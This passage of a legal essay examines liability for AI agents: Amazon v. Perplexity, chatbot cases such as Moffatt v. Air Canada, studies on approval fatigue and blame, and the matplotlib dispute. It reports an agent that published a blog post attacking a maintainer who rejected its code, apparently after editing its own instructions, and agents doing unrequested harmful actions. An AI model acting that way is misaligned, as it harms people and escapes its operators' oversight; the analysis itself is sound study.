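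Browsers identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. Amazon wanted Comet's string to show when the Assistant was active, which would have let Amazon block it. Perplexity's refusal was central to the dispute, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute.

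### The customer's permission and the shop's

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon an injunction that banned Perplexity's Comet Assistant from Amazon.com and required Perplexity to destroy the data Comet had obtained, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. Customers had given the Assistant access to their accounts, but she treated their permission and Amazon's authorization as separate requirements, as PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* explains.

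She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above hers, decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. Users gave it access to their Facebook accounts, and it ran a promotion that sent messages to their friends. Facebook told it to stop and blocked its internet address, but Power Ventures switched addresses and kept going. The court compared this to borrowing a friend's key to a safe deposit box and then bringing a shotgun to the bank, which can throw the visitor out even though the friend gave permission. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) states the rule that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users willingly shared their credentials.

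Perplexity had also received a letter and carried on, so this precedent was a serious problem for it if Perplexity was the visitor. Perplexity objected that any platform could then block outside agents, regardless of what its customers wanted. The Ninth Circuit paused the injunction during the appeal.

### Who entered Amazon's computers

Judge Milan Smith wrote the Ninth Circuit's opinion of 4 August 2026, which lifted the injunction. He didn't decide whether Perplexity had authorization, because he found that it probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers in the first place. His reasoning had four steps:

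1. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. That word covers people and companies. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it can't be the one who gains access.
2. Accessing a computer means entering it or a part of it. The Supreme Court had said so in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021.
3. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.
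4. Perplexity doesn't enter Amazon's computers by using the Assistant as its tool either. The user enters them, with the Assistant's help.

The fourth step is the hardest to justify, and the lack of a direct connection doesn't establish it. A hacker who breaks into a bank through a stranger's hijacked computer may have no direct connection to the bank, but nobody would say that the stranger broke in. The Comet user differs from the stranger because she asked the software to shop for her. The ruling therefore makes most sense if it depends on her request as well as on which computer contacted which.

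Smith acknowledged that earlier cases didn't fit well. The court in *Power Ventures* focused on authorization and, as the law firm Ropes & Gray points out, assumed without much analysis that the company accessed Facebook's servers. *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022) was a more helpful precedent for Perplexity. In that case, a trial judge declined to hold a company liable for a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to users. But the Assistant does more than collect data passively.

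Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applied in this civil case because the same words define both the crime and the civil claim. He worried that under Amazon's theory, ordinary users could face criminal charges for helping Perplexity gain access.

The California claim failed for the same reason, although that statute also covers someone who causes a computer "to be accessed". Smith answered that the question was still who accessed the computer or caused the access, which is less convincing than his reading of the federal law. When Perplexity's server sends the Assistant an instruction to click a link and the browser then requests a page, the instruction is surely one cause of the access. The user's request is another, and a statute about causing access could cover both.

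In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomed the result but stressed that it is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort for the Assistant's actions. Because they were reviewing a preliminary injunction, they decided only what was likely on the evidence so far. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the judges expressly declined to decide whether a developer with more control over its agent could be the one accessing a website.

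### "Order paper towels"

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case before 11 judges. In its petition, Amazon gave the example of a user who tells the Assistant to "order paper towels" without naming a shop. Perplexity's software then picks Amazon, presents the user's stored credentials and clicks through secured pages. Amazon argued that such a user never chose to visit Amazon, so Perplexity made the decision to enter.

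This is a better argument than the one about whether the Assistant resembles an ordinary browser feature. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reports that Perplexity had compared the Assistant to Safari filling in an address at checkout, while Amazon pointed out that Perplexity itself had likened the Assistant to an efficient human shopper. The Safari comparison is weak because Safari doesn't decide where to shop.

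But leaving a choice to someone else doesn't usually make the result theirs alone. In Desai and Riedl's courier example, the boss never mentioned FedEx, but the assistant probably still had authority to use it. Someone who asks for paper towels presumably expects the agent to try a large shop where she has an account. Amazon's argument would be stronger if Perplexity steered shoppers to particular shops for its own benefit, because the choice of Amazon would then serve Perplexity's purposes as well as the user's.

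The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported the petition, saying the ruling created "profound uncertainty" about when the operator of an AI agent is responsible for what the agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). Amazon also complained that the panel hadn't deferred to Chesney's findings of fact, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court rejected Amazon's petition on 10 September, leaving the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

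Civil liberties groups had supported Perplexity. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief with the American Civil Liberties Union, noted that journalists and researchers study online platforms with browser extensions and other automated tools, often through accounts that users volunteer. If a platform could turn that research into hacking by objecting to it, the platform could stop people from investigating it. EFF, a digital rights group, said that big companies often use the statute to bully developers who merely give people new ways to use websites. The judges adopted EFF's technical description of Comet.

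These are good reasons to read a criminal statute narrowly, but they don't show that the user was the one who acted. A court could accept everything the groups said about journalism and still think that Perplexity and its customers entered Amazon's computers together. Amazon also has a real interest in security, because an agent that malfunctions inside a customer's account can do damage that Amazon has to repair. The judges thought Amazon's evidence of that risk was limited.

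### Agents that run elsewhere or on a schedule

Some agents open a browser on their developer's servers instead of the user's computer, so the developer's machines contact the shop directly. This is close to what Power Ventures did. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid such connections, and Ropes & Gray thinks a court might reach a different result if an agent made them.

It would be odd if the matter depended only on whose computer connects to Amazon. A shopper could type the same request into both kinds of agent, see the same pages and receive the same cake tin, yet with one agent she would be the person accessing Amazon, and with the other it would be the developer. Asking whose computer gained access may make sense under a hacking statute, which protects computers from intruders, but it does little to establish whose purchase it was.

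Running a task on a schedule should matter less. If a Comet user tells the Assistant to reorder coffee filters from Amazon every month, she has chosen the shop and her own computer still requests the pages, so Smith's reasoning seems to cover her even if she is asleep at the time. It fits less well if she told the agent only to keep the kitchen stocked and, months later, it goes to a shop she has never heard of. The statute requires intentional access, and perhaps neither she nor the developer intended the agent to enter that shop's computers. If so, nobody would have broken the statute, and the shop would need another kind of claim.

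### The customer who presses record

Copyright law has dealt with a similar question for longer. Many US courts hold that a person makes a copy only if their "volitional conduct" causes it, which roughly means they did something to bring about that particular copy. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a federal appeals court in New York applied this rule to Cablevision, a cable company that let customers record programmes on hard drives at its premises. Television and film companies said Cablevision was making the copies. The court held that the customer who pressed the record button made them, just as the owner of a video recorder would have.

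Cablevision owned and ran the machines, so under this approach an agent on a developer's server could still be carrying out the user's act. Customers could also choose a programme in advance, which suggests that an act the user schedules for later could still be the user's own.

However, the court contrasted Cablevision's system, which automatically obeyed commands, with a human employee who receives a request and then operates the copier. An AI agent falls somewhere between the two. It isn't a person who could have made the copy instead of the customer, but it has to interpret a request like "order paper towels" before it can act. The larger the share of the work that goes into interpreting the request, the less making that request resembles pressing a button.

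The Supreme Court limited this kind of argument in *ABC v. Aereo* (2014). Aereo had thousands of tiny antennas. When a subscriber picked a programme, its system assigned an antenna to that subscriber, made a separate copy and streamed it. Aereo said it only supplied equipment and its subscribers "performed" the programmes. The Court held, by six votes to three, that Aereo performed them too, because Congress had amended the copyright statute in 1976 to cover cable companies and Aereo was doing much the same thing as those companies with different technology.

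*Aereo* didn't abolish the volitional conduct rule, and the Ninth Circuit has continued to apply it. The majority accepted that a user's involvement might matter in other cases. The justices rejected the idea that a clever design could exempt a company from a law Congress had written for businesses like it. This helps Perplexity more than Amazon, because Congress wrote the hacking statute for hackers, not for companies whose customers ask for help with shopping. In both cases the statute's purpose influenced who counted as acting. If Congress passed a law on shopping agents, a court might well find that the developer accesses the shop after all.

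Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, cites another case that supports treating the developer, rather than the user, as the one acting. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), as he understands the facts, RMG gave ticket brokers software for grabbing scarce tickets and kept helping them by relaying their requests through many internet addresses. Ticketmaster won. Goldman suggests that a software provider might become the legally relevant actor once it helps its users enough, but nobody knows how much is enough. Courts would then have to examine each product closely, and he expects inconsistent results and high legal costs.

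### What users risk when the act is theirs

If the user is the one accessing Amazon, Amazon's complaint about access is a complaint about its own customers. This makes Smith's use of lenity look slightly strange, because he wanted to protect users from prosecution as Perplexity's helpers by treating them as the ones who accessed Amazon.

Users are probably still safer on his reading, because access is a crime only if it lacks authorization. A shopper who logs in to her own account has Amazon's authorization, even if she breaks its rules about agents. *Van Buren* supports this. The Supreme Court held that a police officer didn't violate the statute by looking up a licence plate for an improper purpose in a database he was allowed to use. The risk would be greater for a customer who sent an agent in through someone else's account after Amazon had closed her own.

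The user is more exposed to a claim for breach of contract. In a footnote, the court said its ruling did not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through "private terms of service for its users". Amazon is already using those terms against another company's agent, Meta's AI assistant Muse, which it began blocking in September 2026. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse's users saw a popup saying an unauthorized AI agent was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

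Amazon is unlikely to sue a customer over a small purchase, since closing her account would be cheaper. It would rather pursue the developer, Perplexity, but it has acknowledged that Perplexity isn't a party to its conditions of use. It could still argue that Perplexity wrongfully encouraged customers to break their contracts, one of several claims that Wilson Sonsini considers open. Contract claims can succeed even when hacking claims fail. The data company hiQ won an appeal over collecting public profiles from LinkedIn, but it later lost on LinkedIn's claim under its user agreement and accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction, according to Ropes & Gray.

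Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September. Constantin reports that it accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The August ruling depended on the record at the time, so new evidence about how the system works could still change who counts as having entered.

If a bakery owner's AI agent orders from a flour supplier whose website bans such agents, she has probably breached the site's terms, but the order is generally still hers under the statutes on electronic contracts. The supplier might cancel it, though she could hardly refuse to pay on the ground that the site bans agents.

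### A company's own chatbot

When a company puts a chatbot on its own website, the company, not the customer, has set the program to work on its behalf. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the airline's website explained that it didn't give the reduction after travel, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

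Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and he called the argument "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the airline's website. He saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't, and he awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

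Air Canada was liable for its chatbot's answer to Moffatt even though nobody at the airline had seen it first. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it rested on negligence rather than contract. Rivers found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might therefore have had a defence based on the care it took, but the chatbot's words would still be the company's own.

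Courts have since ruled on false statements by chatbots about people and organizations. In 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it, and Walters couldn't show fault or harm. OpenAI therefore won without having to show that the statement was ChatGPT's and not its own. The same year, a Hamburg court issued a preliminary order against xAI because its chatbot Grok had posted a false claim about a campaign group's funding on the social network X. The judges treated the post as xAI's own statement, which is easier to do when a chatbot posts publicly from its company's account than when it answers one user's question.

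Even if a chatbot's words count as the company's, they may not amount to a binding promise. In 2023 a visitor to a California Chevrolet dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell him a new Tahoe for one dollar. The dispute apparently never went to court, but he would have had great difficulty enforcing the deal because he plainly knew the dealer didn't mean to sell at that price. Moffatt had no such reason to doubt the chatbot he used, because a 90-day deadline for claiming a reduced fare is a rule an airline might well have.

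## Experiments and usage records on how people supervise and whom others blame

Nobody at Air Canada saw the chatbot's answer before Jake Moffatt did. But a person must approve what many AI agents do, and the rules on meaningful review assume that this person can judge what the agent proposes. Experiments and company records show how often people judge these proposals, and whom others blame when they don't.

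### Approving a dangerous command

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, until recently asked most users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. To see how well people check these requests, the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

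The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains part of the difference, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the dangerous prompt came at a random point. If it didn't, testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to get through 50 prompts before seeing it.

The testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own code. A programmer whose own database was at risk might check commands more carefully. But even if real stakes tripled the refusal rate, programmers would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

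Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It used the study to justify a new default called auto mode, in which a second AI model, rather than the user, checks the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison (2026), who blogs about AI, agrees that constantly asking people to approve actions doesn't keep them safe, but he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about how well auto mode resists attackers.

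In 2010, the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they traced both complacency and unchecked reliance on a machine's advice to how people divide their attention.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of mistake that result. People follow bad advice, as the testers did when they approved the command, or they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The bakery owner makes the second kind if she overlooks the 400-sack order on her second screen.

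### What helps reviewers notice errors

Explaining the machine's proposal can make people rely on it more. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations help when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. If the agent told the bakery owner that stock was low and prices were rising, it might only reassure her. If it told her that she usually orders 40 sacks, she could quickly check the number of sacks it proposed.

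People also rely on a machine less if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. An owner who first had to type in how many sacks she wanted would almost certainly notice a draft order for ten times as many. But she'd be doing part of the work she got the agent to avoid.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these cases, and in 31, including some of the same cases, the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains, and the user can't see that code in the prompt. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often review works.

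A reviewer's ability to catch errors also depends on how much an approval request covers and when it comes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a general plan can't catch an error in the details of one command. If the agent asks only after doing something irreversible, the request merely notifies the reviewer of what it did.

Organizations can test their reviewers by planting known errors, as Anthropic did. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests using missed errors to decide when a reviewer needs a break, a different task or retraining. It also recommends choosing reviewers who don't benefit when the output is approved. This matters most when a mistake would harm someone else, as when a collection firm's lawyer approves a faulty complaint against a debtor.

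### Approving each act or setting rules in advance

Most people who use AI agents for shopping or email aren't programmers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 Americans who don't work in the software industry. Each supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of emails, calendar entries and an airport trip. The agent proposed 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for the tasks the user had set. The other seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling, went beyond those tasks.

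| Design | Excessive actions blocked | Average number of prompts | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model reviews actions and asks the user about some | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The user sets standing rules first | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Standing rules did worst, mostly because participants approved excessive actions when asked, not because their rules were too permissive. Participants could set each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. They approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40% among people who had no rules and decided on everything. Perhaps people who have written rules assume the rules have already dealt with the worst requests, though the study didn't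 test this.

Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs. A user's confidence is therefore poor evidence of how well she supervised.

The groups were small, and nobody had real money or messages at stake. Yan also added some people to the standing-rules group later, without randomly assigning them.

Participants who approved an excessive action may have welcomed the extra help, so their approval wasn't necessarily a mistake. Among people who decided on every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% let it announce the trip publicly. If they had been clicking without reading, they would have approved both at about the same rate. The difference supports the assumption that approval shows judgment, at least in a short session with plainly worded requests.

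### What users do with their own agents

In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

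In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5% for new users. The most common reason, in 32% of interruptions, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information.

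Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents, but by monitoring them instead of approving each action. That is plausible, and the corrections suggest that someone was following the work. But interruptions may have risen partly because users on automatic approval have to interrupt the agent to stop it, whereas users who approve each step can refuse a prompt.

People were also less involved in harder work. Among customers who build their own products on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic used its model Claude to classify the actions, and the figures leave out any reviews that customers did later in their own systems. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so the pattern may differ for agents that shop or send letters.

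The company also compared real coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent had done something seriously harmful that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Because users chose the mode themselves, the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both described approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in responses to a US government consultation. Microsoft argued for asking people to review only high-impact or uncertain actions. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit this fatigue by wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries. A bakery owner who approved an attacker's order under such conditions would find it harder to call the order a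 forgery, because she clicked the button herself.

### What an approval rate can prove

The 97% figure doesn't prove that many users click reflexively, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do and may well be right. A good reviewer's approval rate depends on how many bad requests there are. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, and a careful user would refuse 30 of them. A perfect reviewer would approve 97%, and so would someone who refused 30 requests at random. A reviewer who caught bad requests only as often as Anthropic's testers did, and approved everything else, would approve 99.6%.

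Anthropic's records are another reason for caution. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. A plan describes what the agent is about to do, and users are likely to have opinions about that. Some probably reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because the plan contains an error, but that preference is also a judgment.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of permission decisions by software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than growing trust. Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that a user who repeatedly lets an agent do a task may have given it implied authority. A court could still find implied authority even if those approvals were habitual, but they would be much weaker evidence that the user considered each request.

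To tell whether review is genuine, someone has to know which requests were bad and check whether the reviewers refused them. An approval rate doesn't show this, and neither does a log entry recording that a lawyer opened a file for four seconds. A firm could plant errors and count how many its reviewers caught. Unlike the sworn statement that helped defeat Raizy Felberbaum's claim, that evidence wouldn't depend on the reviewers' word. But if the reviewers did badly, the firm's opponents could use the results against it.

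A court deciding whether review was meaningful should probably ask what the screen showed and how many requests the reviewer had already seen, though none of this matters much for a contract. Yan's participants, who saw 18 plainly worded requests, clearly distinguished between them, while programmers who had already seen 50 prompts mostly approved a dangerous command.

### Whom observers blame

When both a person and a machine make mistakes, people may blame the person more. In a 2020 paper that first appeared as *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), Awad and colleagues asked participants to judge fatal accidents in cars with a main driver and a second driver who could intervene. Either driver could be a human or a machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both had erred, participants consistently blamed the machine less, as Elish's idea of the moral crumple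 zone would predict.

Later studies have produced mixed results, and some found that people blame automated cars more than human drivers. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested whether blame depends on what the user asked for. In one experiment, about 160 people in Britain and the United States read that an AI system had made money by hacking bank accounts, then rated the user and the system separately for blame from 0 to 100.

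| What the user decided | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| To make money by hacking bank accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| To make money, with no method specified | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Neither the goal nor the method | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants blamed the user much more when the user ordered the hacking, but setting an innocent goal made almost no difference to that blame. These judgments are closer to Yao's theory than to the tool view, because Yao also separates a goal the user authorized from a method the user never saw. In another experiment, participants assigned less causal responsibility to the user when the system's developer was mentioned, but no less to the AI system.

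The story concerned a serious crime. Nobody in it reviewed the hacking beforehand, so it can't show how people would judge a user who approved the hacking without reading the request.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 American mock jurors each judge two of four accidents involving generative AI, including a fake kidnapping scam and a loss of data. At first, 36% of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then explained that the system couldn't legally be at fault and asked the jurors to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that had deployed the system.

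Part of the AI system's share of the blame often moved to the user or the victim instead of the company, in 27% to 73% of the relevant judgments depending on how the researchers calculated it. Because that range is so wide, the study is better evidence that blame shifts than of how much it shifts. The participants also decided alone, whereas real jurors discuss a case. But the jury that divided fault between George McGee and Tesla also couldn't assign any to Autopilot, so a user in McGee's position may end up with a larger share.

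### Whether approval makes an act feel like one's own

Observers seem to hold a person who approves a machine's decision less responsible than one who makes the decision. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, Liu and Li (2026) asked 300 adults aged 18 to 35 about a legal decision that had given too little weight to mitigating information. In one version, an AI system only searched and organized documents, and a human reviewer made the decision. In another, the system recommended a decision that the reviewer could examine and change. In the third, the system did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors before confirming the result.

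On a scale of 1 to 7, participants rated the reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 in the first version, 4.44 in the second and 3.87 in the last. Their ratings of how much the decision was the reviewer's own also fell, from 5.66 to 3.88. The versions differed in several ways at once, so the results don't isolate the effect of a click. Participants were also partly repeating what they had read in the story about the reviewer's role. Still, courts have been stricter with lawyers who sign AI-written briefs than these participants were with the reviewer.

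Supervisors may also feel less responsible when they have little to decide. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each, they had up to seven seconds to choose an action. The screen listed six actions, but an AI system greyed out any it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from. The drone crashed in the last emergency whatever participants chose.

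People offered only one action felt less responsible for the crash than those offered two, four or six, even though they could have rejected the action. Having more than two options made no further difference. This suggests that a screen offering one proposal and an "approve" button may weaken a supervisor's sense of responsibility. But Faas and colleagues warn against adding pointless alternatives to fix this, because such pseudo-choices don't make oversight effective.

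A supervisor's instinctive feeling about an act can also differ from her considered view. People perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they really are, and psychologists treat this illusion as a sign that someone instinctively feels they caused the effect. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) used this illusion in its research. In the second of its two experiments, 50 people pressed a key, a computer voice said "left" or "right", and a game character moved that way to win or lose points.

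The illusion appeared between the key press and the voice, but not between the voice and the movement. When asked afterwards, participants mostly said they had caused the movement if they had chosen the direction. If they had only pressed the space bar and the computer had picked a direction at random, they mostly said they hadn't caused it. A simple game is very different from buying flour, but the result suggests that an owner who had typed "400 sacks" would accept that the order was hers once she thought about it.

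An owner who approves a number the agent chose falls between the two groups, because she doesn't choose the number but, unlike the people who pressed the space bar, can see it before she clicks. None of these experiments compared the same act with and without approval, so they don't show whether the click itself increases blame or the supervisor's sense of having acted.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

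In February 2026, a dispute arose over an AI agent whose operator apparently approved very little of what it did. An account run by the agent, called MJ Rathbun, proposed a small change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the proposal, and the agent responded with a link to a blog post criticizing him (Willison 2026). The post accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and of deciding that AI agents weren't welcome, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, which called the post's author an "alleged AI agent".

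The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator later came forward anonymously, called the project a "social experiment" and apologized. The operator had told the agent to find scientific software projects, fix bugs and blog often about its work. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's account, quotes the operator describing the supervision as "five to ten word replies". When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

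The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One sentence in the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context suggests a "not" is missing.

Shambaugh mostly believes the denial. He puts the chance that the agent acted without direction or approval at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human wrote it while posing as an AI at 5%. He reports on The Shamblog that the attack appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity. This is good evidence that a program was doing the work, but weaker evidence that the operator didn't direct the attack, because the operator could have sent an instruction at any time.

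If the operator ordered or approved the post, it was the operator's statement on almost any theory. If not, the operator had still given the agent a public blog and told it to write there without asking, which amounts to standing instructions with very light monitoring. The post would still be the operator's act under the view that the agent is a tool. Yao would look for a link between the attack and the goal of fixing software, and might decide that the agent had replaced that goal with its own.

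The agent's configuration file makes this harder to settle. It included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", and the agent could edit it. The operator claimed not to know when those lines had appeared. If the operator wrote them, an aggressive reply to a rejection was fairly predictable. If the agent added them, the operator's mistake was to let a program with a public blog rewrite its own instructions without checking the changes.

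The operator's conduct after publication is harder to defend. When the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator replied only that it "should act more professional", and then left the agent running for six days. Even someone who hadn't read the post beforehand could have read it then. A person who learns of a damaging post and leaves it online is responsible for that choice, even if an agent wrote the post.

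Some observers blamed the victim, as some mock jurors did. The Decoder reports that about a quarter of those who commented on the controversy sided with the agent and criticized Shambaugh for rejecting its code. The operator's messages to the agent could settle much of the dispute, but the only activity logs available to Shambaugh were from GitHub, which hosts the code.

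## One purchase under four designs of human control

Only MJ Rathbun's operator knows exactly what instructions the agent received, and a dispute over an ordinary purchase can also lack a record of the instructions. Suppose a firm's buyer tells an AI agent to order 40 office chairs at $150 each, for a total of $6,000. The agent orders 400, for $60,000, and the seller's website accepts the order automatically.

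No court appears to have decided who bears the loss from an AI agent's mistaken order. The nearest ruling is the Ninth Circuit's in Amazon's case against Perplexity. PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026) reports that the court made the person who directs an agent to a password-protected site responsible for the access. But that case concerned computer access, so any answer about the 400 chairs is an inference from contract statutes, agency law and older cases.

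The buyer is an employee, so the law of agency determines whether her order is the firm's. UNCITRAL's guide explains that its attribution rule does not affect that law, because the person using a system may be using it for someone else. If the firm authorized her to buy furniture, an order she places through the AI agent is the firm's order.

### The buyer dictates each step

Under live direction, the buyer reads out the product, price and quantity, and the agent enters each one. If the order is for 400 instead of 40, either the buyer said "four hundred" by mistake, or she said "forty" and the agent entered 400. The seller receives the same clear order in both cases, and the firm is almost certainly bound, because contract law protects the seller's reasonable understanding of the order.

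The cause matters if the firm tries to escape the contract. UNCITRAL's rule on unexpected actions doesn't cover a person's own input errors, which are left to an earlier convention. The rule could cover the agent's error, but only if the seller should have realized the firm didn't expect the order. If "400" appeared on the buyer's screen and she went on to the delivery address, she will also struggle to argue that she didn't know.

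A recording of her voice would show who made the mistake. Without one, the seller has a written order for 400 chairs and the firm has only her word that she said 40.

### The buyer approves a summary in three seconds

Suppose instead that the agent shows her one line, "400 office chairs at $150, total $60,000", and she clicks "approve" after three seconds. The firm is bound to the seller even though she decided quickly. Three seconds is long enough to read that line, so she couldn't easily claim that the order was unexpected. She also consented before the order went out, so it binds the firm without later ratification.

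*Delegating to Machines* (Mathews, Radke and colleagues, 2026), a slide deck for a privacy conference, describes confirmation steps as "legal evidence" as well as good design. A confirmation is still evidence even if the person has stopped reading such prompts, and here it would help the seller.

If the summary instead read "Office chairs, $150 each. Approve?", the buyer would be agreeing to the price without knowing how many chairs she was buying. Chopra and White could say that her click gave no actual authority for an order of 400. The seller would answer that the order came through the firm's authenticated account, which Mathews and colleagues give as a basis for apparent authority. The firm would probably still be bound, because the seller never saw the summary.

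If the summary hides the quantity, this mainly strengthens the firm's claim against the company that designed the summary. That company's contract may place all responsibility on users, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts might refuse to enforce such a broad disclaimer.

### What a signed mandate contains

A screenshot of the summary would prove what it showed, but the seller can't see the buyer's screen. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 partly to give sellers and payment companies a shared record of what the user authorized. In April 2026 it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for passwordless login.

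Kaushik, the Alliance's chief technology officer, says Mastercard has contributed a companion system called Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google to turn a user's authorization into evidence that others can check. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, has released a draft framework of its own. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would let companies register and retrieve what a consumer authorized.

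These systems are new. As of July 2026, the software company Lumar (2026) rated AP2's adoption as "early pilots" and knew of no verified case of an outside company using it in a live product.

AP2 records consent in two digitally signed documents called mandates. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes an open version of each, which sets limits for a future purchase, and a closed version, which authorizes a specific purchase.

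| | Checkout Mandate | Payment Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | The seller | The holder of the buyer's payment details, the card network and the seller's payment processor |
| Open version | Permitted sellers and products, with the quantity of each | Limits such as a maximum payment, a total budget, permitted payees and dates |
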